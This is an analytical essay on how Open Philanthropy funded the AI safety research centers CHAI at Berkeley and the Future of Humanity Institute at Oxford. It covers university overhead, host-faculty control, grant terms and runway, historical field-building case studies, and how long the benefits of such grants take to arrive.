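# Funding university centers for AI safety: the grants to CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute

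## The two centers, their funder and how a university research center is paid for

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford are academic research groups that have studied the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). CHAI opened in 2016 and is still operating, while FHI ran from 2005 until April 2024. From 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy supported both, helping to found CHAI and backing a large expansion of FHI.

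Each center was always part of a university, which employed the staff, held the money and signed the contracts. Anyone who gave to a center was therefore also dealing with its university.

### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became a separate organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It began working on AI safety in 2015, according to its announcement of the new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It made the founding grant to CHAI and the large grants to FHI under the old name.

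The organization's staff find and recommend grants, and others provide the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several legal entities that award these grants, including the Good Ventures Foundation. For most of its history, the organization worked mainly as outsourced staff for that foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Good Ventures lists the CHAI grant on its website, and Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) names Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy together as the donors of FHI's largest gift. A center funded this way has to persuade a small professional staff, and its income depends largely on one fortune.

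### The two centers

CHAI is led by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used AI textbooks. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* is dated 29 August 2016. Open Philanthropy supported the launch with a five-year grant and named seven other professors as co-investigators or collaborators: three at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. The planned research centered on how a machine could learn what people value, for example by inferring it from their behavior.

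The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI, the older of the two centers, in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, who was also paying for a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford (now the Oxford Martin School). In the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years and about 40 staff at the peak. The staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and worked on AI, pandemics and the long-run future of humanity. The institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to its closing statement.

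### Who employs, who holds the money, who approves

Open Philanthropy's grant for CHAI went to UC Berkeley. A 2021 award for FHI's training programs went "via the University of Oxford", according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*. A center normally has its own name, director and budget, while the university holds the bank account and the employment contracts. Within the university, the host faculty has most of the daily power. This is the department that employs the center's staff, holds its money and approves its hiring.

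The University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, written for a national research assessment, is the philosophy faculty's account of its own arrangements. A Faculty Board decides which research areas get resources and where to make appointments. The faculty sets up a center only after finding a significant source of medium-to-long-term funding, and it secures office space before letting staff numbers grow. Its core consisted of 55 professors and associate professors, who set the direction of research. Three established centers employed 67 more people, 34 of them at FHI. Those centers brought in £18.6 million of research income over the assessment period, while the whole faculty won a little over £27 million. If the two figures count the same things, the centers earned about two-thirds of the total. The centers' junior researchers and the faculty's other early-career staff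 shared one representative on the Board's research committee.

The submission to assessors and Sandberg's account agree on who decides, although such a submission shows the rules at their best and Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased. Sandberg recalls that outside faculty members sat on appointment panels, so FHI's early hires had to make sense to philosophers who did not work on its topics. He writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy.

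The university also takes a share of the grant for overhead, the running costs (buildings, payroll, legal and finance offices) that no single project causes. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits that share to 10% of direct costs for universities, so a university can take up to $10 of a $110 grant, leaving $100 for the project. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, published under the funder's old name, sets the same cap but does not give the rate for the grants of 2016 to 2018. Ten percent is not unusual for a foundation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information*, a guide for its own grant-seekers, lists maximum rates of 10% for American universities at the Gates Foundation, 20% at the Ford Foundation and 0% at the Grable Foundation.

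Capping what a funder pays toward costs does not reduce the costs themselves. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a brief on federal research money from the largest American teachers' union, describes universities covering the unpaid part to keep labs running and retain research staff. In a small humanities faculty, much of the unpaid part is probably administrators' time, and a center that doubles in size uses a lot of it. The faculty then has a financial reason to limit hiring, whatever it thinks of the research.

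A donor can ease this by paying for administration openly. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as those that do not belong to a specific project, so an administrator who works only for the funded project would seem to count as a direct cost. Open Philanthropy also tried to bypass the host university by recommending $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK. A charity that receives and spends money on a group's behalf from outside the university is called a fiscal sponsor.

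### Why the staff are on short contracts and the leader often is not

Universities tend to hire researchers on contracts that end when the grant does, because a grant lasts three to five years and a permanent post commits the university for decades. Sandberg says FHI also kept its contracts to two or three years because dismissing anyone at Oxford was close to impossible, so it let contracts expire to part with people who had not worked out. He guesses that about 30% of those it hired were offered an extension.

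A university can also close a whole center by letting its staff's fixed-term contracts expire. If the staff were permanent, the university would have to go through redundancy procedures. In late 2023, Oxford's philosophy faculty declined to renew the contracts of FHI's last staff.

A leader with tenure, or its local equivalent, does not depend on the center's grants for a job. Russell held a named chair at Berkeley before CHAI existed and would keep it if CHAI closed. Hilary Greaves, who founded the Global Priorities Institute in the same Oxford faculty as FHI, was already an associate professor there. A tenured leader can also continue as principal investigator, the senior academic who leads a funded project and answers for it to the university and the funder. This matters to donors because if the principal investigator leaves, there may be nobody entitled to spend the grant. Tenure protects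 the leader's salary and standing but does not directly protect the center's postdoctoral researchers, so a center can lose all of them and still have a director.

### One donation, from decision to payday

Suppose a foundation wants to give £550,000 over three years so that an institute in a philosophy faculty can hire two researchers. At a 10% overhead rate, £500,000 goes to the project and £50,000 to the university. The order of events varies between universities, but it runs roughly like this:

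1. **The application.** The institute's director, or another senior academic, asks the faculty to support the bid. Oxford's philosophers require a faculty member's backing for outside fellowship applications, to make sure that they fit the faculty's priorities. The host can refuse here, and the funder may never hear about it.
2. **The funder's decision.** Program staff recommend the grant and the foundation approves it. The host has no vote.
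3. **Acceptance.** The university's research or development office checks the donor, the terms and the overhead rate. It can bargain for months, or turn the money down.
4. **The account.** Finance staff set up a project account and release the funds into it. Sandberg reports that one small FHI grant took 308 emails to get through this stage, after both the funder and the university had approved it.
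5. **The post.** The faculty authorizes the job, settles its grade and finds a desk. It can delay for lack of space or administrative time, and a general hiring freeze stops everything at this point.
6. **The selection.** A panel draws up a shortlist and interviews. Its members can reject the director's preferred candidate, or insist on a conventional academic record that the best applicant lacks.
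7. **The contract.** The university issues a contract that ends with the grant, the researcher moves to the city, and the first salary arrives at the end of the month.

If the three years begin when the university accepts the money but the researchers start nine months later, each works for 27 months instead of 36, and about £125,000 of the £500,000 is left unspent unless the funder agrees to an extension. Good people are also harder to hire on short contracts. Open Philanthropy committed part of its 2018 award to FHI at once and, as Good Ventures also recorded, made the rest conditional on successful hiring. Under such terms, a slow faculty delays the donor's payments as well as the center's hiring.

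### Grant term, runway and payoff horizon

Three different lengths of time come up whenever people discuss these grants, and confusing them leads to bad decisions.

The **grant term** is the number of years over which the funder pays. It was five years for CHAI's founding grant and three for FHI's 2018 award. Open Philanthropy thought long-term support would make it easier for Russell to recruit. This is the usual argument for a longer term, because a good candidate with other offers wants to know that the job will last.

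**Runway** is how long a group can keep working on the money it holds or can count on, which is roughly that money divided by yearly spending. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) reports that in early 2017 FHI was spending about £1 million a year and had about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, money that a center may spend on anything within its purpose. Those reserves alone would last about four months. The grant was to raise them to £1.327 million, enough for about sixteen months. FHI had other income, but most of it came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly and in large blocks. With a larger reserve, it could make a job offer without waiting to hear about a pending application, or keep somebody on between grants.

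The formula assumes that the group is free to spend its money, which FHI was not always able to do. Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 award stayed unspent because the faculty restricted FHI's hiring. If the host has stopped approving contracts, a runway calculated from the bank balance can greatly overestimate how long the group can keep operating.

The **payoff horizon** is the time from a grant until most of its expected benefit has arrived. For research, it can be far longer than the grant term. Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and he published it as *Superintelligence* in 2014, nine years after FHI opened with three years of funding. Anyone who judged the founding grant when it ran out in 2008 would have missed the book, which Open Philanthropy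 later considered the institute's most significant output.

When results are expected to take longer than the grant term, the donor is also betting on renewals. Over twelve years, a center funded by three-year grants would need three renewals. If each had an 80% chance, the center would have a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of reaching year twelve. With five-year grants it would need two renewals, and the chance would rise to 64%. The 80% is invented, and real renewals are not independent, since a center that is doing well tends to keep its funders. Having enough funding in hand for a long period helps a center survive a missed or late renewal. It doesn't protect the center if its host lets staff contracts lapse, a risk that needs its own estimate.

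### Chronology, 2005 to 2024

Sandberg's history and the funder's own grant pages supply most of these dates.

- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford, initially for three years.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **August 2016:** Russell launches CHAI at Berkeley with a five-year grant from Open Philanthropy.
- **March 2017:** Open Philanthropy recommends general support for FHI, mainly to build up its reserves.
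- **June 2017:** Open Philanthropy becomes an independent organization.
- **July 2018:** Open Philanthropy recommends its largest award to FHI, over three years.
- **2020:** The Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising.
- **2021:** FHI's largest team, which works on AI governance, leaves Oxford and becomes the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.
- **Late 2023:** The faculty decides not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
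- **16 April 2024:** FHI closes.

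## Why fund a university center: the case for academic standing

A donor who wants more research on AI risk could pay researchers directly or support an independent nonprofit, avoiding a university's hiring panels and host faculty. A university center is the better choice only if the university provides something the donor cannot easily buy elsewhere. In Open Philanthropy's case for funding CHAI, this was mostly academic legitimacy, the acceptance of a topic as proper work by a discipline's established researchers, departments and journals. Its case for funding FHI depended much less on legitimacy.

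### The argument for CHAI

Open Philanthropy treated the center as field-building, which is spending meant to create a lasting community of researchers on a topic. It expected a center to make it much easier for researchers to discuss AI safety, learn about it and perhaps build a career on it. Russell also wanted to find PhD students and postdocs and train the people who would continue the work, according to Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

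A doctoral student who wanted to work on AI safety in 2016 needed a supervisor who would accept the topic, reviewers who would recognize the results as machine learning, and later a hiring committee that would count them in the student's favor. A center supplies the supervisor directly. The grant's value to the donor depends on what would have happened without it. The donor gains nothing if the students the center attracts would have worked on safety anyway, or if they change topics when they graduate.

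Open Philanthropy also thought that researchers already working on AI safety could give it more of their time and do better work. Russell had grants from the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, but Open Philanthropy understood that he had committed most of that money or soon would. More funding would clearly help, though it would have helped almost as much if Open Philanthropy had funded the same professors without a center.

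The reason that does require a university is the hope that a well-funded center at a major one would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. If this works, it will also help people outside Berkeley. A student in another department can point to CHAI when a skeptical supervisor asks whether AI safety is a real research topic. This effect could be worth more than all of the center's own papers, but it would happen slowly and in other departments, where a funder would have trouble seeing it.

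Open Philanthropy recorded only one numerical forecast for the grant. It estimated a 50% chance that, after two years, the center would have reached a certain level of spending and at least one of the funder's technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. This is a weak test of academic standing, since a center could pass it without changing any skeptic's mind.

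Open Philanthropy also had reasons to back Russell himself, which would have justified paying for his time and students even if nobody had proposed a center. It thought he was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior, mainstream academic that it knew of, and considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation.

The two arguments support each other at first. A new center has no reputation, so it relies on its leader's, and other computer scientists could not easily dismiss Russell as an outsider because he co-wrote their standard textbook. The arguments have different implications for when he retires. A successor can take over if the value lies in the field, but if it lies mainly in Russell, the donor should expect much of it to leave with him.

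Without Open Philanthropy's grant, there would probably have been no CHAI in 2016. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. He had applied for a large National Science Foundation grant, but the competition was stiff and the decision was months away. The grant's effect on the research is less clear, because Russell and his colleagues would still have done some of the same work without it.

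### Why the case for FHI was different

Open Philanthropy (2017) said little about standing in a discipline when it explained its grant to FHI the following March. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought Bostrom was a particularly original thinker on AI, global catastrophic risks and technology strategy, and saw the chance to increase his output as a key potential benefit. Beckstead was also impressed by the other researchers' breadth and their commitment to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI risk.

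FHI also worked with Google DeepMind on technical safety research. Their connection went back to when DeepMind was new. Sandberg records that Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011. If engineers at a leading AI developer adopt an idea, it matters little whether a philosophy journal would have published it, so this kind of influence doesn't depend on academic legitimacy.

The two grants could fail in different ways. If CHAI published good papers but machine-learning departments kept ignoring the topic, the main argument for a center would have been wrong. The FHI grant could have succeeded even if academic philosophers ignored the institute completely, as long as Bostrom wrote something important or DeepMind used the institute's work. If anything, FHI's academic standing was a weak point, since Open Philanthropy worried that the institute's limited skill in machine learning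 would hurt its credibility on that subject.

Like any university center, FHI needed its host's approval to hire, but its funder mainly valued things the host did not supply. The Oxford name presumably helped FHI recruit and get a hearing from governments, but a philosophy faculty could not give anyone standing in machine learning.

### What the history of other fields shows

In 2016, Open Philanthropy supported the general case for a center by citing staff member Luke Muehlhauser's "in-progress investigation" of field-building. The organization's impression was that new academic centers are "a very common part" of successful philanthropic efforts to build fields. The results appeared in Muehlhauser (2017) on 9 April, more than seven months after CHAI's launch, so the CHAI decision relied on a provisional reading of the evidence.

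*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes eight fields and movements: bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, environmentalism, animal advocacy, neoliberalism and the conservative movement in American law. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled the young field of AI risk as he saw it in mid-2016 and that had useful written histories.

Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation, individual donors and a federal agency paid for the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started what became the field's leading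 journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which grew to 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

Early hires at the Kennedy Institute wrote two of the most influential texts in bioethics, the *Belmont Report* and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they probably played a major part in the change.

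Bioethics is only a loose comparison for AI safety. Bioethicists gained much of their authority because courts and government commissions needed experts when doctors weren't filling that role, and many doctors resented them for it. Robert Baker, whose history Muehlhauser quotes at length, adds that in Europe organized medicine never gave up medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. American bioethics therefore succeeded without first winning over doctors, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to have a place within machine learning. The Hastings Center, the most prominent early bioethics center, was also an independent institute rather than part of a university.

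Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, is closer to what Open Philanthropy had in mind because it took hold inside existing law schools. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with money from the Volker Fund, a conservative foundation. The law professor Henry Manne then raised money for multi-week seminars that taught economics to law professors. He later added seminars for judges and founded the first law-school center for the subject, at the University of Miami. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars.

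In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began funding programs, and sometimes whole centers, at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more received Olin programs between 1986 and 1989. Open Philanthropy hoped Berkeley would have a very similar effect on other computer science departments.

However, law and economics was already becoming mainstream when most of those centers opened. Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser follows here, presents the Olin money as a way to secure the field's place in more schools after its ideas had begun to gain acceptance. Those ideas were also unusually productive. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that a scholar could take up a new area of law and write something revolutionary within weeks. Funding a center is riskier when nobody yet knows how to make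 progress in its field.

The time from first funding to visible results varied a lot. The dates below come from Muehlhauser, and the intervals are approximate.

| Field | Early step | Visible result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Hastings Center opens, 1969 | Most medical schools require a course, 1984 | 15 years |
| Law and economics | First work at Chicago, 1940s and 1950s | Subject enters the legal mainstream, 1980s | 30 to 40 years |
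| Neoliberalism | 26 thinkers meet, 1938 | Dominant economic outlook in the US and UK, 1980 | About 40 years |
| American geriatrics | Hartford Foundation concentrates on the field, early 1980s | Much larger specialty after 560 grants, 2012 | Up to 30 years |

Perhaps the best argument for academic legitimacy comes from two of the eight fields that grew very slowly. Advocates of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build objects atom by atom) sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of scientists in neighboring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists objected, and by one cryonicist's account the cryobiologists' professional societies blocked cryonicists from joining. In 2016, research on AI risk was vulnerable to some of the same problems, because its best-known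 work was a bestseller by a philosopher. A center run by a respected computer scientist, with other established professors attached, was a sensible precaution.

Muehlhauser worked mostly from books, many of which he skimmed, and calls every case except bioethics more impressionistic and even more likely to be mistaken. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. Even for bioethics, he says it is hard to know what would have happened without the philanthropists, who "got lucky" in how far their early efforts went. He is unsure that quarrels with other scientists made any difference to cryonics and nanotechnology, since the simplest explanation is that the ideas may not work.

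His published conclusion is also more modest than the sentence on the CHAI grant page. He writes that most of the obvious methods for building a field have been tried and often work, and he lists centers alongside workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and requests for proposals. That supports funding a center as one reasonable option among several, but gives no reason to prefer a center to fellowships.

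### How many centers failed?

Even if nearly every successful field had new academic centers, that would be little evidence that centers help without a count of the centers in fields that failed. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of attempts to build a field succeed and that 90% of the successes included a new center. If 90% of the failures included one too, then learning that an attempt has a center leaves its chance of success at 20%. If only 30% of the failures did, the chance rises to about 43%. The case from history therefore depends on the share of failures with centers, which Muehlhauser did not try to estimate.

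Foundations fund centers as a matter of habit, so the share of fields in which they try one could well be high. The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, has funded them in at least three unrelated fields. Between 1984 and 2004 it and several other funders helped build eighteen university centers for conflict resolution, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*. It later gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for work on cyber policy. In 2022 it joined the Omidyar Network in more than $40 million of grants for centers that would rethink capitalism, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Major Philanthropies Launch Effort to Establish Multidisciplinary Centers at Leading Academic Institutions* (2022). If funders try a center almost every time, centers will be common among the successes whether or not they help.

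*Assessing Philanthropic Impact* (Weber and Long, 2021) provides a rare count of what happened to a whole group of grantees. From 1997 to 2002 the W.K. Kellogg Foundation funded 19 American organizations, 17 of them universities, to teach and study nonprofit management. About 20 years later, three appeared to have stopped or cut back their programs. Another five had closed the unit that received the grant or had taken on a different purpose. The other 11, or 58%, were still doing recognizably similar work. Among the universities alone, the figure was ten of 17, or 59%.

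For a donor who cares about lasting institutions, 58% after two decades seems decent. The other grants weren't necessarily wasted. Yale's program had shrunk by the time of the study, but it had trained researchers who still led the field. The Mandel Center at Case Western Reserve University closed in 2012, even though Weber and Long regard it as extremely successful. They also warn that a program built around one professor may not survive that person's departure if it isn't firmly connected to the department's mission. CHAI clearly runs this risk because it relies on Russell, although his co-investigators reduce it somewhat.

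The study offers some direct evidence that a grant can bring standing. Former grantees recalled that Kellogg's money made university administrators take notice and helped the grantees raise funds elsewhere. One said that it "had the effect of 'waking up' central administration" to the subject. But the money had less influence on the professors who decided on tenure. At large research universities, they continued to reward academic research over the work with local nonprofits that Kellogg most wanted.

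Long is a former Kellogg program officer, and he and Weber interviewed only people who replied to their emails, so the praise deserves some skepticism. A bigger problem is that the field was growing rapidly before the program began. American universities offered 17 nonprofit management programs in 1990 and 76 in 1997, the year Kellogg launched the program. Earlier grants from Kellogg and other foundations may have contributed to that growth, but much of the later growth might have come without this program.

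Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) has a similar weakness. It found that enrollment in cyber programs had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and many interviewees were confident that the academic centers would outlast Hewlett's support. But most of the evidence came from grantees, experts and other funders, and the evaluation praised the field's gains without establishing how far Hewlett was responsible for them. Some interviewees thought that the large early grants had discouraged other funders by making their money seem unnecessary. A founding grant to an AI safety center could have the same effect, which would make the center more dependent on a single donor.

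### The case against a university center

A critic can value academic legitimacy and still think that a university center gains it by changing its research. Reviewers and hiring committees reward papers that fit an existing discipline. The questions that drew a donor to AI risk may not fit any discipline, and a young researcher who wants a permanent job will learn to avoid them.

FHI's early years are good evidence for this. Sandberg recalls that its members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. FHI's first large project was a European study of the ethics of human enhancement. The institute produced the required reports and tried to keep some time for the questions its members cared about more. It published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, which was very productive by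 ordinary standards, but Sandberg thinks a fair number may have been written mainly to satisfy grants.

Money can remove part of this pressure. Sandberg quotes an explanation from the time that the institute was short of unrestricted funds and so had to chase academic grants and do the work that came with them. A donor like Open Philanthropy can solve that problem with a long, flexible grant, but it can't do much about careers. A postdoc whose contract ends in two years still needs publications that impress a committee at another university, even if the funder doesn't require them.

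Universities are also slow. A PhD takes about five years, and publication can add a long delay. In the autumn of 2023, researchers from AI Impacts, Oxford and Bonn surveyed 2,778 authors from top AI conferences about the future of AI. Their study appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* only in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. They had circulated a preprint in January 2024, but anyone who needed a journal publication for a job application would have had to wait.

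The most worrying possibility is that the discipline adopts the name "AI safety" without working on the original problem. This happened to nanotechnology, a field Eric Drexler created around molecular assemblers. When the United States later set up a national nanotechnology program, it largely excluded him, according to Muehlhauser, and the money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology. A machine-learning department could likewise apply the "AI safety" label to reliability research it was already doing, and a funder who only counted safety papers would wrongly conclude that the field was thriving.

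These objections apply more strongly to FHI than to CHAI. In the month CHAI launched, Russell and his colleagues published one of the first papers connected with its program, on how a robot could infer a person's goals while working with them. Conn describes the method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a potentially better way for a machine to learn those goals. Machine-learning researchers could read and criticize the paper as ordinary technical work, so meeting the discipline's standards mostly served the donor's aims too. Much of FHI's work was about which problems would matter decades from now. No discipline had established standards for judging that, and the pressure to look respectable was more likely to divert the work from its purpose.

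Peer criticism is also useful in itself, because a group that never has to convince outsiders can stay wrong for a long time. Cryonics is an example of how isolated such a group can become. The university's demands were probably worth accepting for technical research on AI safety, but the argument for accepting them is much weaker for exploratory strategy.

### Did the standing of AI safety rise?

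Support for safety research among machine-learning researchers clearly grew. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, about half of the respondents wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing the risks of AI. In 2022 and 2023, about 70% did. That increase of about 20 percentage points is hard to dismiss, even though only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part and researchers who want more safety research won't necessarily hire someone who does it.

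AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey in the summer, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proportion had already risen by then. It barely moved over the following year, when public interest in AI grew rapidly, so ChatGPT cannot explain most of the change. CHAI had been open for six years and might have contributed, but so might other safety groups and the rapid progress in AI before ChatGPT, including systems that beat the best human Go players and wrote fluent text.

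Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory also estimated that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, though they still made up only about 2% of AI research. It defines AI safety broadly, including much work on reliability and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs). Some of the growth may therefore be the relabeling that critics of university centers fear, and the count does not distinguish that from new work on the dangers that concerned Open Philanthropy.

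In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Such support would have helped a graduate student in 2016 justify working on AI safety. But both men have said that the abilities of recent language models changed their minds. Their own accounts therefore suggest that progress in AI influenced them more than anything a research center did.

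Governments later took up AI safety too. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million program for research on safe learning systems, but Open Philanthropy paid for part of it, so the program partly reflects the same donor's spending. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that November and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio and backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. All of these came after ChatGPT or close to it, when governments had many reasons to worry about AI that did not depend on the centers at Berkeley and Oxford.

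Progress in AI is probably the main reason that AI safety became respectable, at least from 2023. This weakens the claim that a center was needed to secure the topic's place within machine learning, since that progress might have been enough without one. The argument about training people is stronger. In bioethics, the commissions and court cases of the 1970s and 1980s created demand for expertise, and bioethicists had influence because they had already spent years on the questions. Free-market economists were in a similar position when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited their rivals. When governments and companies began looking for AI safety researchers in 2023, a student who had started a PhD at CHAI in 2017 could already have finished it, while one who had waited for ChatGPT to make the topic respectable would still have been in the first year.

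## How long the bet needed to pay off

A student who started a PhD at CHAI in 2017 and finished in 2023 would have graduated about two years after the center's founding grant ended. Open Philanthropy said how long it would fund the two centers, but not when it expected most of the benefit. Its only dated prediction for CHAI, about spending and reputation, had a two-year horizon. Any longer horizon has to be inferred from how long it takes to set up a center and train people, and Open Philanthropy might have chosen different dates.

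### A schedule of expected benefits

If a new center needs a year to hire staff and admit students, CHAI's first doctoral students would start in autumn 2017. A doctorate takes five or six years. Graduates then need perhaps four more years, as postdocs and in a first permanent job, before they lead their own groups. The first students in those groups need another five years to graduate. These timings are assumptions, and some computer scientists move faster.

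The last column of the schedule is a guess at how the total benefit divides among the stages.

| Expected benefit | Years after launch | Date for CHAI | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First papers and workshops by the center's own hires | 2 | 2018 | 10% |
| A body of research that others can build on | 5 | 2021 | 20% |
| First doctoral students graduate | 6 to 7 | 2022 to 2023 | 20% |
| Those graduates lead their own groups | 10 to 11 | 2026 to 2027 | 25% |
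| Their students graduate, and other departments accept the topic | 15 to 16 | 2031 to 2032 | 25% |

With these shares, half of the benefit arrives by year 7 and three-quarters by year 11, so the horizon is about ten years. A donor who mainly wanted the research could use a horizon of six or seven years. But Open Philanthropy's main argument for a center was academic legitimacy, which is the last benefit to arrive, and the fields in Muehlhauser's case studies took 15 to 40 years to produce visible results. Ten to twenty years therefore seems a fair inference for CHAI.

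FHI's benefits are harder to date. Open Philanthropy said the largest parts of the 2018 award were for an education and training program and for staff working on biosecurity and AI governance. People can leave a training program for a useful job after two or three years, so some of the benefit should have come sooner than at CHAI. But FHI's most valued output was a book published nine years after the institute opened, and nobody could have predicted when the next one would appear.

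### Long benefits, short grants

On this schedule, only 30% of CHAI's benefit would arrive during the founding grant. The first students would start with four years of the grant left, which is less time than a doctorate takes. FHI's 2018 award ran for three years, and a 2021 award for its early-career programs ran for two.

If each renewal again has an 80% chance, a center on five-year grants has a 64% chance of reaching year 15, and one on three-year grants has a 41% chance. Some of the later benefits would still come even if a center closed, though. If CHAI had closed in 2023, its first graduates could still have gone on to lead groups elsewhere. The first renewal mattered most because without it, those students might not have finished.

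Longer commitments were possible. The Leverhulme Trust had spread its grant to Russell over ten years, and the National Science Foundation grant he had applied for would also have run for about ten. Open Philanthropy's leaders understood that the work would take time. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization, wrote in a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that steady, long-term support for growing fields was one of the things philanthropy does best, and he called this activity "necessarily slow".

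He also planned to review the organization's work on AI after about a year, which may have made a shorter commitment more appealing. A five-year grant lets the funder move its money if the center disappoints or the field changes, but it makes recruiting harder than a ten-year grant would. The center was meant to produce results over ten to twenty years, so the plan depended on renewals that the funder presumably expected to make but had not promised.

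### What the funder believed about timing

A center with secure funding can still produce its benefits too late if the technology it was preparing for arrives first. Karnofsky (2016) set out Open Philanthropy's view of the timing in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, less than four months before CHAI opened. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness".

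Open Philanthropy later restated Karnofsky's prediction as at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He had been fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He also thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away.

Karnofsky gave expert surveys little weight because he believed most respondents answered without much thought. In the survey he considered most useful, which Bostrom had co-written, researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean answer 2034. He relied more on long discussions with three early-career researchers: Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI developer Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the major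 unsolved problems in AI, and he found no clear sign that the list was especially long or that the problems would take decades to solve. He acknowledged that the three were close friends of his and not a representative sample.

He considered 20 years an urgent deadline because philanthropy often takes that long to work. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI in that period was negligible, he would still have made AI risk a focus area, but with a lower priority.

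### The chance that a benefit arrives in time

A simple model turns a forecast like this into a discount on late benefits. Assume that in every year before transformative AI arrives, it has the same chance of arriving. If the chance of arrival within *T* years is *p*, then the chance that it has not arrived by year *t* is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*).

With a 10% chance within 20 years, a benefit due in year 15 arrives in time with probability 0.9^(15/20), or 92%. The last column below shows how large that benefit must be, relative to one due in year 2, for the two to be equally valuable.

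| Chance of arrival | Chance per year | In time if due in year 2 | Year 5 | Year 15 | Size needed in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 20 years | 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 92% | 1.07 times |
| 50% within 20 years | 3.4% | 93% | 84% | 59% | 1.6 times |
| 50% within 5 years | 12.9% | 76% | 50% | 13% | 6 times |

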